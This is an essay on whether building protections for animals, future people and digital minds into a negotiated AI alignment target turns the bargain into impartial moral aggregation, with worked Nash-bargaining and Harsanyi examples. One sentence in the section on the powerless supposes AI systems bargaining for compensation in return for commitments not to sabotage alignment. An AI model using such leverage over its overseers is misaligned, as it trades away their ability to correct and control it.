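# Whether protecting the powerless turns a bargained AI target into impartial moral aggregation

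## What a bargained AI target is and whom it leaves out

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend and in keeping with what people value. Part of the work is technical, getting a system to pursue a given objective reliably. Another part is choosing that objective, called the alignment target, which is difficult because people disagree about right and wrong. One answer is a bargained target, an objective that parties with different values settle on by negotiating and that each can accept for its own reasons. Real people can conduct the negotiation, or a computer can model it. But a powerful AI system would also affect beings who can't negotiate, including animals and future people, and a bargain made without them need not give them anything.

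Designers could settle on a target more simply by picking a moral theory and building the system to follow it. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, doubts that this will satisfy many people, because realistically there will always be disagreements, however much one might hope for an ethical principle so compelling that everyone accepts it at once. Designers could also go by people's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that even defenders of this approach admit it faces the problem of social choice, which is how to get from many people's preferences to one decision. The usual solution is to add up what each option is worth to everybody and choose the one with the largest total. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, observe that this seems the obvious, theory-neutral method but has an often-ignored rival in contractualism,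 the tradition that looks for terms people could agree to.

### Lloyd's case against voting and averaging

Lloyd (2024), in *Disagreement, AI alignment, and bargaining*, criticizes two AI targets that other ethicists designed with moral disagreement in mind. One is the moral parliament. In the automated version that *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes, a program simulates stakeholders with different values, the delegates deliberate, negotiate and vote, and the AI follows the outcome. The other target is socially expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness on a given moral theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. The AI averages an option's choiceworthiness across theories, giving more weight to theories with more support among the stakeholders, and picks the option with the highest average. Lloyd argues that both proposals have several problems,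 above all that they fail to select attractive compromises that are available. He proposes instead a target drawn from bargaining theory.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, illustrate such a compromise with a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. Jane wants to give away her savings. She is equally torn between total utilitarianism, on which extra happy lives make the world better, and anti-natalism, on which bringing people into existence is bad. She could fund a fertility programme, which would lead to two more children, or a contraception programme, which would lead to two fewer. On both theories, buying bed nets against malaria also does some good, but less than the programme that theory favours. If Jane splits her money between the two programmes, their effects cancel out and the money achieves nothing. The same would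 happen if a representative of each theory controlled half of the money and they could not make a deal, because each would fund its own programme whatever the other did. If they could make a deal, they would spend all the money on bed nets.

If we replace the two theories with two groups of citizens and the donation with an AI's policy, the case has the structure that worries Lloyd.

Averaging has problems too, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) list two in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*. First, an average makes sense only if there is a common unit for comparing what is at stake on different theories, and it is unclear where that unit would come from. Second, an average invites fanaticism. Suppose 1% of the stakeholders hold a theory that values one option at 1,000 and the alternative at 0, while the other 99% value the first option at 0 and the alternative at 10.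 The 1% get their preferred option, because it averages 10 and the alternative averages 9.9.

### The disagreement point, the surplus and the Nash formula

Bargaining theory starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party would get if they reached no agreement. The surplus is what agreement makes available beyond that point. Usually there are many agreements that would leave everybody better off than the disagreement point, and the theory has to choose among them. The standard rule is the Nash bargaining solution: of all feasible outcomes that give every party at least its disagreement payoff, take the one that maximises the product of the parties' gains. With $u_i$ for what party $i$ gets under the agreement and $d_i$ for what it would get without one, the rule is to maximise

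$$(u_1 - d_1)\times(u_2 - d_2)\times\dots\times(u_n - d_n).$$

Suppose two parties can divide 100 units if they agree, and they value each unit equally. Without agreement the first gets 30 and the second gets 10, so the surplus is 60. If the first party receives $x$, the second receives $100 - x$, and the product of their gains is $(x - 30)(90 - x)$. This product is largest at $x = 60$, where the first party gets 60 and the second gets 40. Each gains 30, so the product is 900, whereas an even split would give $20 \times 40 = 800$. The party with the better fallback gets more, and if its fallback rose to 50, it would get 70.

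Because the gains are multiplied, rescaling one party's payoffs doesn't change which agreement has the largest product. If the first party's payoffs are measured in units a thousand times smaller, every figure becomes a thousand times larger, and so does the product for every possible agreement. So nobody has to say whether a unit matters more to one party than to the other, and a party can't get its way by attaching enormous numbers to its own concerns.

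Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also use a weighted version, in which each party's gain is raised to a power that reflects how much support its view has. One of their examples makes it easy to check Lloyd's complaint about compromises. It has three options. One is worth 1 on the first view and 0 on the second, another is worth 0 on the first and 1 on the second, and a compromise is worth 0.7 on both. Lotteries between the options are allowed, and the disagreement point is 0 for each view. The table gives the outcome under three rules and its value on each view.

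| Rule | 60% of stakeholders hold the first view | 75% hold the first view |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | First view's favourite (1, 0) | First view's favourite (1, 0) |
| Highest expected choiceworthiness | Compromise (0.7, 0.7) | First view's favourite (1, 0) |
| Weighted Nash solution | Compromise (0.7, 0.7) | Compromise with probability 5/6, otherwise the first view's favourite (0.75, 0.58) |

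So voting fails to select the compromise in both columns, and averaging fails to select it once the majority is large. But the averaging row treats 0.7 on one view as the same amount as 0.7 on the other, which is the assumption in dispute. The voting row also assumes that delegates only vote. Delegates who traded votes could reach the compromise, but then bargaining would produce it, and somebody would have to specify how the bargaining runs. The published abstract of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* describes the parliamentary model as so far extremely underspecified for this reason.

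Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of averaging. One difficulty they note is that when the parties are moral theories inside one person's head, there is no fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree, so the theorist has to make up a disagreement point.

### Bargains between real parties

For Critch, the parties are states, companies, or a couple who buy a domestic robot, and if they fail to agree, each side gets its own machine. Between states, that could mean an arms race, with less time for anyone to make the systems safe. Critch infers that the question of whose values a shared system ought to serve is moot unless each side prefers sharing to having its own system, because otherwise nobody will build the shared one.

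Critch's mathematical result concerns Pareto-optimal policies, those that nobody can improve for one party without making another worse off. He proves that when the parties hold different beliefs about the world, a machine generally can't achieve Pareto optimality by maximising a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. A Pareto-optimal policy must judge each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs, and over time it must shift weight towards the party whose beliefs better predicted what the machine observes. Suppose two parties start with equal weights, and the machine then observes something to which the first had given a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.3. The weights move to 0.75 and 0.25. Both parties can welcome this arrangement in advance, as they would a bet, because each expects its own forecasts to do better. Critch's theorem doesn't set the starting weights, so the parties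 have to bargain over them. A being that isn't a party has no starting weight, and it can't gain any later because the policy compares only the parties' forecasts.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse apply the idea to the whole accessible universe in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Suppose most people would be content with a pleasant, common-sense utopia, while a smaller group wants as much total wellbeing as the universe can hold. If the majority got the Milky Way and the minority got all the other accessible galaxies, both groups would get very nearly the best future they can imagine. MacAskill and Moorhouse think trade of this kind is the most likely route to a future that is close to the best achievable, if conditions are right.

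They acknowledge that the gains shrink when both sides want unlimited resources for incompatible purposes, because then neither side can give up much without a significant loss. They also warn that someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to extort resources from someone who does. The outcome of any bargain depends on each party's power and on what would happen without an agreement, both of which change over time.

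### What mutual advantage is supposed to achieve

All these bargains are justified by the mutual-advantage rationale, which defends an agreement on the ground that each party does better with it than without it, judged by that party's own ends. People who will never agree about ethics can therefore accept the same agreement. In the split of 100 units, the first party has reason to prefer 60 to 30 whatever it plans to use the units for, and it needs no opinion about what the second party does with its 40.

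Under this rationale, agreements are also supposed to last, because each party would lose 30 units by walking out. That is true only while the fallbacks stay the same. If the first party's fallback rose to 65, it would do better by leaving an agreement worth 60, so a bargained target for a system that runs for decades would need a way to renegotiate or enforce the agreement.

Another argument for a bargained target is that parties who distrust an AI system's designers don't have to take the designers' ethics on faith, since the values come from the parties and each can check its own gain. How strong this argument is depends on who sets the disagreement point and decides who counts as a party, and critics dispute whether anyone can do either without moral assumptions.

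Researchers have begun to use negotiation in alignment work, though in rougher forms than the theory. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter language model by having it negotiate with a copy of itself. They generated 1,100 moral and practical dilemmas and 25 pairs of opposed personas, such as one that minimises cost and one that maximises quality. The two copies had up to seven rounds to agree on a plan. Another model judged whether they had agreed and scored the final answer from 0 to 5, with 0 for a failed negotiation. During training, the agreement rate on test dilemmas rose from about 91% to about 97%. An AI judge also compared randomly sampled answers from the trained and original models for how well they resolved the conflict, and the trained model won 63% of the comparisons. The researchers concede that faster agreement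 may indicate premature compromise.

The researchers' reward measures "Collective Agency", a standard they chose themselves that covers knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. This is unusual in bargaining theory because the reward doesn't measure what either persona gained over a fallback. A persona's gains affect the result only because both copies must agree, so the mutual-advantage rationale applies to at most part of the design.

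*Negotiative Alignment* (Mushkani, Berard and Koseki, 2025) comes closer to the theory, but its bargaining is still only a proposal. The researchers worked with 35 Montreal residents, including wheelchair users, seniors and LGBTQIA2+ people, though only twelve of them rated pictures of streets on a scale of 1 to 4. Some LGBTQIA2+ participants gave one street a 4 for accessibility while wheelchair users gave it a 1, a difference that an average would hide. The researchers propose building formal bargaining into AI tools for urban design, using either Nash's rule or the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives each party the same proportion of the most it could have hoped to gain.

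In one dilemma from the study by Anantaprayoon and colleagues, a client tells a therapist about an old crime for which somebody else is now in prison. One persona must honour the client's confidentiality and the other must pursue justice for the innocent. The trained model proposes guiding the client towards confessing voluntarily. The prisoner takes no part in the negotiation, but he does well because one of the negotiators is required to look after his interests.

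### Those with nothing to bargain with

Here, a powerless party is a being whom the target affects but who can neither add to the surplus nor reduce it by refusing or threatening. This definition excludes some weak parties. A small country with a fallback of 10, for example, isn't powerless if the others need its signature, and in the split above it gains as many units as its stronger partner.

Animals meet the condition. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that much past moral progress happened because mistreated groups spoke up for themselves, through persuasion, protest and strikes. Humans slaughter some 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can do none of these things. Future people meet the condition too, since they don't exist when the parties bargain and so have nothing to withhold. Those whom the agreement prevents from existing will never be able to object. Some people with severe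 cognitive disabilities can't understand an offer or act on a refusal. Their families may bargain for them, but the outcome then depends on the family's concern and leverage.

If AI systems or simulated persons turn out to have welfare, these digital minds could be either included in the bargain or left out. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that people could design such minds never to complain about their servitude. But *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, from the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, lists things AI systems might bargain over, including compensation for their labour and for commitments not to sabotage alignment. A system has bargaining power if it can credibly offer or withhold something of that kind, whatever its moral status, and the capacity to suffer does not by itself give it any.

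To see why the powerless get nothing, suppose the two parties in the earlier example set aside $z$ units for animals. They now have $100 - z$ to divide between themselves, and they still maximise the product of their own two gains. Every unit for the animals reduces at least one of those gains, so the product is largest when $z$ is zero. Nash's formula gives something to any being whose gain appears in the product, provided there is a surplus to share. The animals get nothing because of the rule for whose gains are included. The mutual-advantage rationale gives a reason to include a party only when the others need its agreement, and these two can reach the whole surplus of 60 without the animals' agreement.

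The bargain may even leave the animals worse off than no agreement would, because only the parties are guaranteed not to fall below the disagreement point. If the most efficient way to produce some of the 100 units is to farm animals more intensively than either party would have done alone, the calculation counts those units without subtracting the harm to the animals.

An important practical exception arises when a party to the bargain cares about the powerless, because that party may then bargain for their welfare. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that even if most people cared little about digital beings, a minority who did care could secure considerable improvements in their welfare, as long as everyone else had to give up little to provide them. This protection depends on the minority existing and having enough to offer in return. An extortionist could also exploit the minority's concern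 by threatening to harm the beings it cares about.

### Ways of bringing them in

A designer who finds this unacceptable can add a trustee, a reserved share or a constraint to the bargain. A trustee negotiates on behalf of a powerless party, so that its gain enters the product along with the others' gains. A reserved share is a fixed fraction of the resources that goes to the powerless party whatever the others agree. A constraint limits the outcomes that the parties may choose, for instance by setting a floor, a minimum level of welfare below which no agreement may push the powerless party. *Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues*, an essay of August 2026, proposes a target that combines a constitutional mechanism for keeping moral philosophy able to develop further with a protected welfare floor for existing moral patients, meaning beings whose welfare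 matters morally. Because the floor covers only existing patients, future people would have to rely on the constitutional mechanism.

The designer could also drop bargaining and use impartial aggregation, which ranks outcomes by combining everyone's interests under a rule that ignores who has power. A hen's suffering then counts whether or not the hen has anything to withhold. A bargained target with trustees, reserved shares or constraints is called a protected bargain. The objection to protected bargains is that the reason for counting the hen comes from impartial aggregation, while the target is still defended on the bargaining ground of mutual advantage.

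## The objection, premise by premise

According to the collapse objection, a protected bargain has lost its mutual-advantage rationale and is really an ethical theory. The argument has five steps.

1. What justifies a bargained target is that every party gains by its own lights, so nobody has to accept a contested moral theory.
2. On that ground, powerless parties get nothing beyond what the others happen to want for them.
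3. Trustees, reserved shares and constraints give them more.
4. So these protections rest on a moral premise.
5. A moral premise that fixes who counts, and for how much, leaves the bargain no work to do. The target is impartial aggregation under another name.

The earlier division of 100 units illustrates steps 2 and 3. Two parties who don't care about animals take 60 and 40 and leave the animals nothing. If a designer first reserves 10 units for the animals, the Nash rule gives the parties 55 and 35. Step 4 concerns the reason for reserving those 10 units. Unless the parties have self-interested reasons to give them up, it has to be something like "animals can suffer, and that matters", which is a moral claim. Step 5 is the easiest to dispute, because it moves from one moral claim to a whole theory.

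### Mutual advantage and impartiality

Political philosophers had this argument about the social contract, the idea that rules are legitimate if the people who live under them would agree to them. David Gauthier, a leading defender of contracts between self-interested people, makes a demand close to step 1. He thinks that anyone who proposes a system of moral constraints must justify it to the people it would bind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*. Cook (2015), in *Liberalism, Contractarianism and the Problem of Exclusion*, says contract theories are distinctive because they treat principles as justified by people's choice of them, rather than as chosen because they are already justified. A reserved share for animals seems to reverse this order, since the designer includes it because they think it is justified, whatever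 the parties would have chosen.

Brian Barry, in *Theories of Justice* (1989), distinguishes justice as mutual advantage from justice as impartiality. On the first view, justice arises because everybody benefits from limits on the pursuit of self-interest. Nielsen (1994), in *Justice as a Kind of Impartiality*, explains how far the two views differ. Under mutual advantage, people follow the rules because they benefit from doing so. The terms have to reflect bargaining power because otherwise, Barry argues, any party whose share understated its power would have an incentive to upset the agreement. Under impartiality, people follow the rules because they believe that what happens to others matters in itself, and just terms are those that people would agree on if nobody could turn bargaining power into advantage.

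A protected bargain combines mutual advantage with impartiality. The two parties divide their 90 units according to their fallbacks, while the animals' 10 units don't depend on power. Will Kymlicka and Barry think such mixtures are incoherent, and they accuse John Rawls of producing one. Nielsen doesn't think the two ideas are rivals. He thinks impartiality defines justice, and mutual advantage gives people prudential reasons to behave justly.

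Barry's objection to mutual advantage is partly about motivation. Cross (2001) explains in *A Theory of Impartial Justice* that Barry wants a theory of justice to supply a motive for behaving justly, a criterion for just rules, and a satisfactory connection between the two. Barry argues that mutual advantage fails to provide this connection, because self-interested people will look for ways to break their agreements without getting caught. A reserved share makes this problem worse, since each of our two parties would gain 5 more units if they scrapped the share.

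Gauthier replies that people do best in the long run if others trust them, and that the surest way to seem trustworthy is to be trustworthy. Jonathan Wolff adds that cheating threatens an agreement only if it is widespread, which is an empirical question. Cross finds it strange to settle what justice is by asking which arrangements last, and an AI target gives another reason to agree with him. If the system enforced its own target, the parties might be unable to cheat, and the animals would keep their 10 units, but the parties would still have had no self-interested reason to accept that share.

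Allen Buchanan (1990) draws a similar distinction but starts from the beings who have claims. He calls the mutual-advantage view "justice as self-interested reciprocity" (as noted in Lister 2010, *Justice and Reciprocity*). He contrasts it with subject-centred justice, on which a being's claims depend on its own features, such as its needs, and not on what it can do for or to others. A hen may have a claim on the subject-centred view but has none on the mutual-advantage view. The distinction concerns where claims come from, so it can matter even when the outcome is the same. For example, a farmer might give a hen more space because she needs it or because customers like to see it.

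Lister also explains why protections added to a contract theory look suspicious. Jonathan Quong had suggested that such a theory could provide for severely disabled people at a later stage, by appealing to a natural duty to aid people in distress. Lister thinks this will seem ad hoc if the theory's basic principles apply only to people who cooperate fully, because the addition comes from our conviction that disabled people have legitimate claims and not from the logic of the theory. The complaint in step 4 is the same, with hens in place of disabled people.

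### Kymlicka's dilemma

Kymlicka's "Two Theories of Justice", also from 1990, criticizes both kinds of contract theory. Together, his criticisms form a dilemma in which one kind isn't moral and the other isn't really a contract.

The first half of the objection concerns contracts for mutual advantage. Nielsen quotes Kymlicka's claim that mutual advantage is "an alternative to justice, not an alternative account of justice". Such a contract can leave out young children, people with severe cognitive disabilities and future generations, because they cannot retaliate against those who harm them. Others may treat them kindly but have no duty to. One might reply that exploiting the weak never really benefits the powerful, but Nielsen calls this a chancy empirical claim, since powerful people can be secure for a long time.

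Nielsen also finds a weakness in Kymlicka's verdict. It appeals to everyday morality, and theorists like Gauthier are willing to give up much of everyday morality for something they consider more rational. Designers of a bargained target have an even easier reply, which is that they never offered a theory of justice, only a target the parties could accept. So this half of the dilemma does little to undermine an unprotected bargain unless its designers also claim that it treats animals and future people as it should.

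The second half concerns contracts on impartial terms. Barry and Thomas Scanlon look for principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Kymlicka objects that it makes no sense to ask what a baby or a dog could reasonably reject, yet both have moral status, because their lives can go better or worse and their wellbeing matters. He concludes that the foundation is equal consideration of interests, and that agreement is valuable only insofar as it serves this. He grants that agreement remains important in politics and for finding out what is right. Nielsen replies that Kymlicka does not explain how anyone knows that all interests matter equally, and suggests that agreement may have a role there.

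Albert Weale makes a related complaint about Barry, who imagines people choosing rules under conditions that already embody moral equality. Weale thinks the imagined agreement adds nothing to the moral premises behind it. Cross replies that Barry offers the agreement only as an aid to clear thinking, and that we could do the same thinking without it. This is a reasonable defence of a thought experiment, but it would defeat the case for a bargained target. If designers could have worked out the target without the parties, they can't tell the parties that it came from their agreement.

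### The objection in writing on AI

In *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, Robinson (2023) asks how an AI system should make decisions for people who disagree about morality. She divides the answers into three kinds. A moral solution applies a moral theory or principles and largely ignores the details of the disagreement. A compromise solution uses those details to find a fair or acceptable result. An epistemic solution treats people's opinions as evidence about what is right.

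One of her examples involves Emma and Fred. Emma thinks they ought to give their holiday money to charity, and Fred thinks they have no obligation to. A system that used a moral solution would apply a theory such as utilitarianism. With a compromise solution, it might have them give away half. With an epistemic solution, it could assign a probability of 0.5 to each opinion and recommend giving all the money, because failing to meet a real obligation would be much worse than giving unnecessarily.

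In this scheme, a bargained target is a compromise solution, while a reserved share is part of a moral solution if designers impose it regardless of what the parties think. Robinson's treatment of Rawls supports the suspicion that something presented as an agreement can really be an ethical theory. Rawls asks what principles people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Robinson classifies this as a moral solution, even though it involves an agreement, because the result can be entirely independent of what the people affected actually think.

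But her scheme doesn't imply that a mixed design is really a moral solution. She recommends looking first for principles people agree on, or would agree on, and then using another method for the disagreement that remains. She also assumes, for simplicity, that the system's designers already know whose disagreement matters and that everyone gets equal weight. Step 5 depends on whose disagreement matters and how much weight each person gets.

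In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020) examines proposals for AI systems that follow the combined ethical views of society. One of these, coherent extrapolated volition, would have a superintelligent system work out what views people would ideally hold if they were as intelligent as it is. Baum argues that designers must make three decisions before any such system can start: whose views to include (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). They can't leave standing to the process, because the process needs an initial group. For example, women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote because men had voted to give it to them.

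Robots already manage livestock in some places, and Baum uses them to show how much depends on standing. If robots learn their values only from humans, they could perpetuate the abuse of farm animals, or make it worse if the callousness of farm managers replaces the empathy of farmhands. Robots that also learn from the animals may treat them better, and in an extreme case might conclude that the animals should go free. Cows can't tell designers what they value, so designers would have to make sweeping assumptions about it. Somebody alive today would have to act as a proxy for future people.

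Baum's argument supports two conclusions. The first is that designers can't avoid ethics by handing the decision to society. His discussion of standing makes a strong case for this. In a follow-up, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, he notes that people could manipulate society's values by changing who exists, through fertility policy or genocide, and that we need ethics to judge which manipulations are bad.

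The second conclusion is that there may be no important difference between following society's views and building in a predetermined ethic. For example, a self-driving car might save energy for the sake of future generations under either approach, if that approach counts them. But the two approaches needn't always lead to the same decision, because two systems that count the same people can still measure and combine their interests differently. Baum himself allows that following society's views may reduce how much designers impose their own.

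His paper is about social choice, but the objection is sharper when applied to bargaining. Unlike a voting rule, the mutual-advantage rationale for bargaining specifies who should be included, namely anyone whose agreement the others need. A designer who adds a hen overrides that criterion and needs a reason from outside the rationale to do so.

Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, write that work on machine ethics typically involves moral aggregation, which includes combining different values, whereas work on value alignment tends to rely on social aggregation to deal with the variety of people's values. A designer who sets a reserved share may weigh a hen's suffering against human interests, which is moral aggregation. The parties' bargain over the rest is a form of social aggregation. Step 5 is true only if the designer's weighing leaves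 nothing for the parties to decide.

### Why one moral premise is not a whole theory

A premise can be moral without being impartial. Lister argues that someone who can easily rescue a drowning person has a duty to do so, whether or not that person would return the favour. Because this duty of aid doesn't depend on reciprocity, it can protect beings who have nothing to offer. But it doesn't settle how the rescuer should weigh all of the other person's interests against all of her own. A welfare floor for animals could rest on a similar duty to prevent severe suffering, and the parties could still divide everything above the floor according to their power.

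Cook proposes a different moral premise. He would extend equal standing to everyone with whom we share goals in the right way, including children and people with disabilities who can't make a rational agreement. This protects people whom a bargain for mutual advantage could ignore. But it depends on relationships, so it would probably do little for people born a thousand years from now. A designer who adopted it would still favour some of the powerless over others.

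Even an impartial premise doesn't have to lead to adding up interests. Suppose 95% of people benefit from a policy at the expense of the other 5%. If the benefits are large enough, the policy produces the highest total. Barry's requirement that nobody could reasonably reject the rules is meant to exclude policies like this, and Cook says that contract theorists value agreement because it protects individuals from being sacrificed for a greater total.

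A moral premise can also leave much of the outcome open. If the designer in our example reserves 10 of the 60 units of surplus for the animals, the parties still have 50 to divide, and both do better than they would without a deal. If the designer reserves all 60, the parties get only their fallbacks of 30 and 10. So a protection leaves nothing to bargain over only if it takes the whole surplus or specifies how the parties must divide what remains.

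A critic could respond that the designer needed some reason for choosing 10 units rather than 20, and that any such reason involves weighing the animals' interests against the parties'. This is a good point, but the reason may be limited. Perhaps 10 units are enough to prevent severe suffering, and the designer has no opinion about anything beyond that. The critic would be right about a designer who first worked out which overall outcome was best for everyone and then chose protections that would make the bargain produce it, because that designer would have settled the target before the parties bargained.

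### Three tests for collapse

"Collapse" could mean several things, which can be tested separately. The outcome test is whether a protected bargain chooses what an impartial rule would choose. The power test is whether the bargain stops responding to changes in power. The ground test is whether the bargain's justification is wholly moral.

The table applies the first two to our example. Each entry gives the amounts for the first party, the second party and the animals. The impartial rule used here makes the worst-off claimant as well off as possible. It treats the animals as one claimant and assumes that a unit is worth the same to each claimant. Other impartial rules would give different figures.

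| Rule | First party's fallback is 30 | First party's fallback is 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash rule, no protection | 60, 40, 0 | 70, 30, 0 |
| Nash rule, 10 units reserved | 55, 35, 10 | 65, 25, 10 |
| Impartial rule | 33⅓ each | 33⅓ each |

The protected bargain doesn't match the impartial rule in either column. It still wouldn't match if the designer reserved a full third for the animals, because with a fallback of 30 the first party would then get about 43 and the second about 23. Seth Baum's suggestion that the difference between two approaches may be unimportant depends on the outcome test, and so does the claim that the target is impartial aggregation under another name. To establish that claim, the two rules would have to keep agreeing as circumstances changed, since they could agree in one case by coincidence.

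The power test is the relevant test of the charge that the bargain makes no difference. When the first party's fallback rises from 30 to 50, that party gets 10 more units and the second party gets 10 fewer, while the animals' share stays the same. So power still affects how the parties divide the rest, though it no longer affects the animals' share. By Barry's standard the result isn't impartial, because one party has turned its bargaining power into an advantage. A target could also be unaffected by power without being impartial, for example if it always gave everything to the first party.

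The ground test matters most for the versions of the objection that draw on Buchanan and Kymlicka, because both are concerned with what a being's claims rest on. Mutual advantage explains why the first party should prefer 55 units to its fallback of 30, but not why it should accept 55 when it could have had 60 without the protection. The justification is moral for the 10 reserved units but not for how the parties divide the other 90. The protected bargain has therefore not collapsed completely on this test either, but it has lost part of its original defence.

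### What the parties were promised

The charge matters because the designers promised the parties a target that wouldn't require them to accept anyone's ethics. Suppose the first party is a state whose citizens think animals have no moral status. If the state asks why it should get 55 units and not 60, the designers can answer only with a moral claim that its citizens reject. The state can still check that it gains 25 units over its fallback, but it can't check whether 10 units is the right amount to reserve for the animals without entering the ethical argument that the bargain was supposed to avoid.

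The state might sign anyway, since 55 is better than 30. But both parties would do better still if they made a separate agreement that left out the animals' share. If they can do that, the protection lasts only as long as they choose to keep it. If someone can stop them, that person is imposing an ethical view and should have to defend it against rival views, just as a designer who built in a moral theory would.

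Perhaps nobody could have kept so strong a promise. Robinson considers the principle that a decision may not presuppose any moral claim that people dispute. Reserving a share for animals would violate this principle. She doubts that we can rationally accept the principle without also ruling out disputed claims of other kinds, and she points out that people may also disagree about how to handle disagreement. If her doubts are correct, the designers should have promised something weaker, such as relying on as few disputed moral claims as possible.

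The state's complaint does not depend on step 5. The state loses the same 5 units to a moral view it rejects, whether the designers relied on utilitarianism or only on a duty to prevent severe suffering.

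## When a bargain and a weighted sum choose the same outcome

Any outcome a Nash bargain selects also maximizes some weighted sum of the parties' utilities. Since utilitarians add up utilities, a critic could take this result to settle the outcome test for every case and say that a bargained target was a form of aggregation all along, even though the protected bargain didn't match the impartial rule in the division of 100 units. But the result applies equally well to a bargain that gives animals nothing, so it can't show that protecting them turned the bargain into an ethical theory.

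### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi published the best-known argument for adding up utilities in 1955. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains it using an example with two people and four fruits. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least. Ann also likes apples, and Bob likes strawberries. Suppose a banana has a utility of 1 for each of them and a coconut has a utility of 0. If an apple is exactly as good for Ann as a 70% chance of a banana and a 30% chance of a coconut, an apple has a utility of 0.7 for her. These utilities measure how a person's options compare with gambles, but they don't yet show whether Ann enjoys her apple more than Bob enjoys his strawberry.

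Harsanyi makes two assumptions. The first is that moral judgments about gambles obey the standard axioms of rational choice, so we can assign a moral utility to each outcome for Ann and Bob together. The second is a Pareto principle: if one gamble is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good morally, and if it is also better for somebody, it is morally better.

Now compare two ways of using a coin. We could give Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry on heads, and give both of them coconuts on tails. Or we could give Ann an apple and Bob a coconut on heads, and Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry on tails. Either way, Ann has an even chance of an apple and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry. By the Pareto principle, the two gambles are therefore equally good. If we count two coconuts as zero, it follows that giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry is worth exactly as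 much as Ann's apple on its own plus Bob's strawberry on its own. Moral value is then a weighted sum,

$$w_{\text{Ann}}\,u_{\text{Ann}} + w_{\text{Bob}}\,u_{\text{Bob}}.$$

Ann's weight is the moral value of giving her a banana while Bob gets a coconut, on a scale where giving both of them bananas is worth 1. The theorem doesn't fix this number. Someone who gave Ann a weight of 0.99 and Bob 0.01 would satisfy all of Harsanyi's assumptions.

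To get equal weights, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a Principle of Impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. This principle makes sense only if we can compare different people's well-being. In another argument, Harsanyi imagines a rational and sympathetic observer who chooses with an equal chance of taking anyone's place. In both arguments, the equal weights come from a moral assumption added to the requirements of consistency and Pareto.

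Amartya Sen pointed out that even a sum with equal weights may not be utilitarian. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. If two people have five units of well-being each, their total utility is about 4.47. If one has ten units and the other has none, it is about 3.16. The equal distribution has the higher sum of utilities even though total well-being is the same. This is prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. To show that a bargain is utilitarian, a critic would therefore have to show that the weights are equal on a common scale and that utility rises linearly with well-being.

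*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that an AI system follow people's idealised views. It warns that a system that combines people's preferences in any way other than adding up their normalised utilities may make a choice that is bad for everyone. But *Total utilitarianism is fine* distinguishes the claim that maximising a weighted sum can produce any Pareto-optimal outcome from the stronger claim that Pareto-optimal outcomes must be produced that way. Harsanyi needs his assumptions about moral judgment to reach the stronger claim, while the critic's rewriting of a bargain as a weighted sum uses only the weaker one.

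### How to rewrite a bargain as a sum

Critch proves the weaker claim for AI policies. Every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities, each calculated from that party's own beliefs. His proof requires the feasible set to be convex, meaning any mixture of two feasible outcomes is also feasible. He ensures this by letting the machine choose at random between two policies before its first action.

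For the Nash solution, we can calculate the weights. As Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note, maximising a product of gains is equivalent to maximising the sum of their logarithms. When a party's gain rises slightly, its logarithm rises by that amount divided by the gain. The weight of party $i$ is therefore

$$w_i = \frac{1}{u_i - d_i},$$

with $u_i$ taken at the Nash solution. To see why these weights work, suppose some other feasible outcome had a higher weighted sum. Because the feasible set is convex, the parties could move a small step towards that outcome. The step would raise the sum of the logarithms, and so the product of the gains. But the product was already as large as possible, so no such outcome exists.

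Any Nash bargain in which all the parties gain can be rewritten as a weighted sum in this way, with or without added protections. The same weights also make the parties' weighted gains equal, because each party's gain multiplied by its weight is 1. Rewriting a bargain as a sum therefore doesn't prove that it is utilitarian, since the equal weighted gains would be an equally good argument that it is egalitarian. Matveenko, in *Bargaining powers, a surface of weights, and implementation of the Nash bargaining solution*, traces this double property to the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who looked for outcomes that some set of weights would make both efficient and equitable. Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, similarly shows that a utilitarian and an egalitarian would both choose the Nash outcome if everyone's utilities were suitably rescaled.

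The important difference is where the weights come from. A utilitarian decides how much each person's interests count and then looks for the best outcome. In a Nash bargain, the weights depend on each person's gains, so we can't calculate them until we've found the outcome. If the options or the fallbacks change, the weights may change too.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that no sum with fixed weights can reproduce the Nash rule's choices across all cases. Under such a sum, if two options are tied, a coin flip between them is tied with both. The Nash rule can rank the coin flip above both. Suppose each of two parties gets 1 from its favourite option and 0 from the other's, with disagreement payoffs of 0. The product of their gains is 0 under either option, but a coin flip gives each party an expected gain of 0.5, so the product is 0.25.

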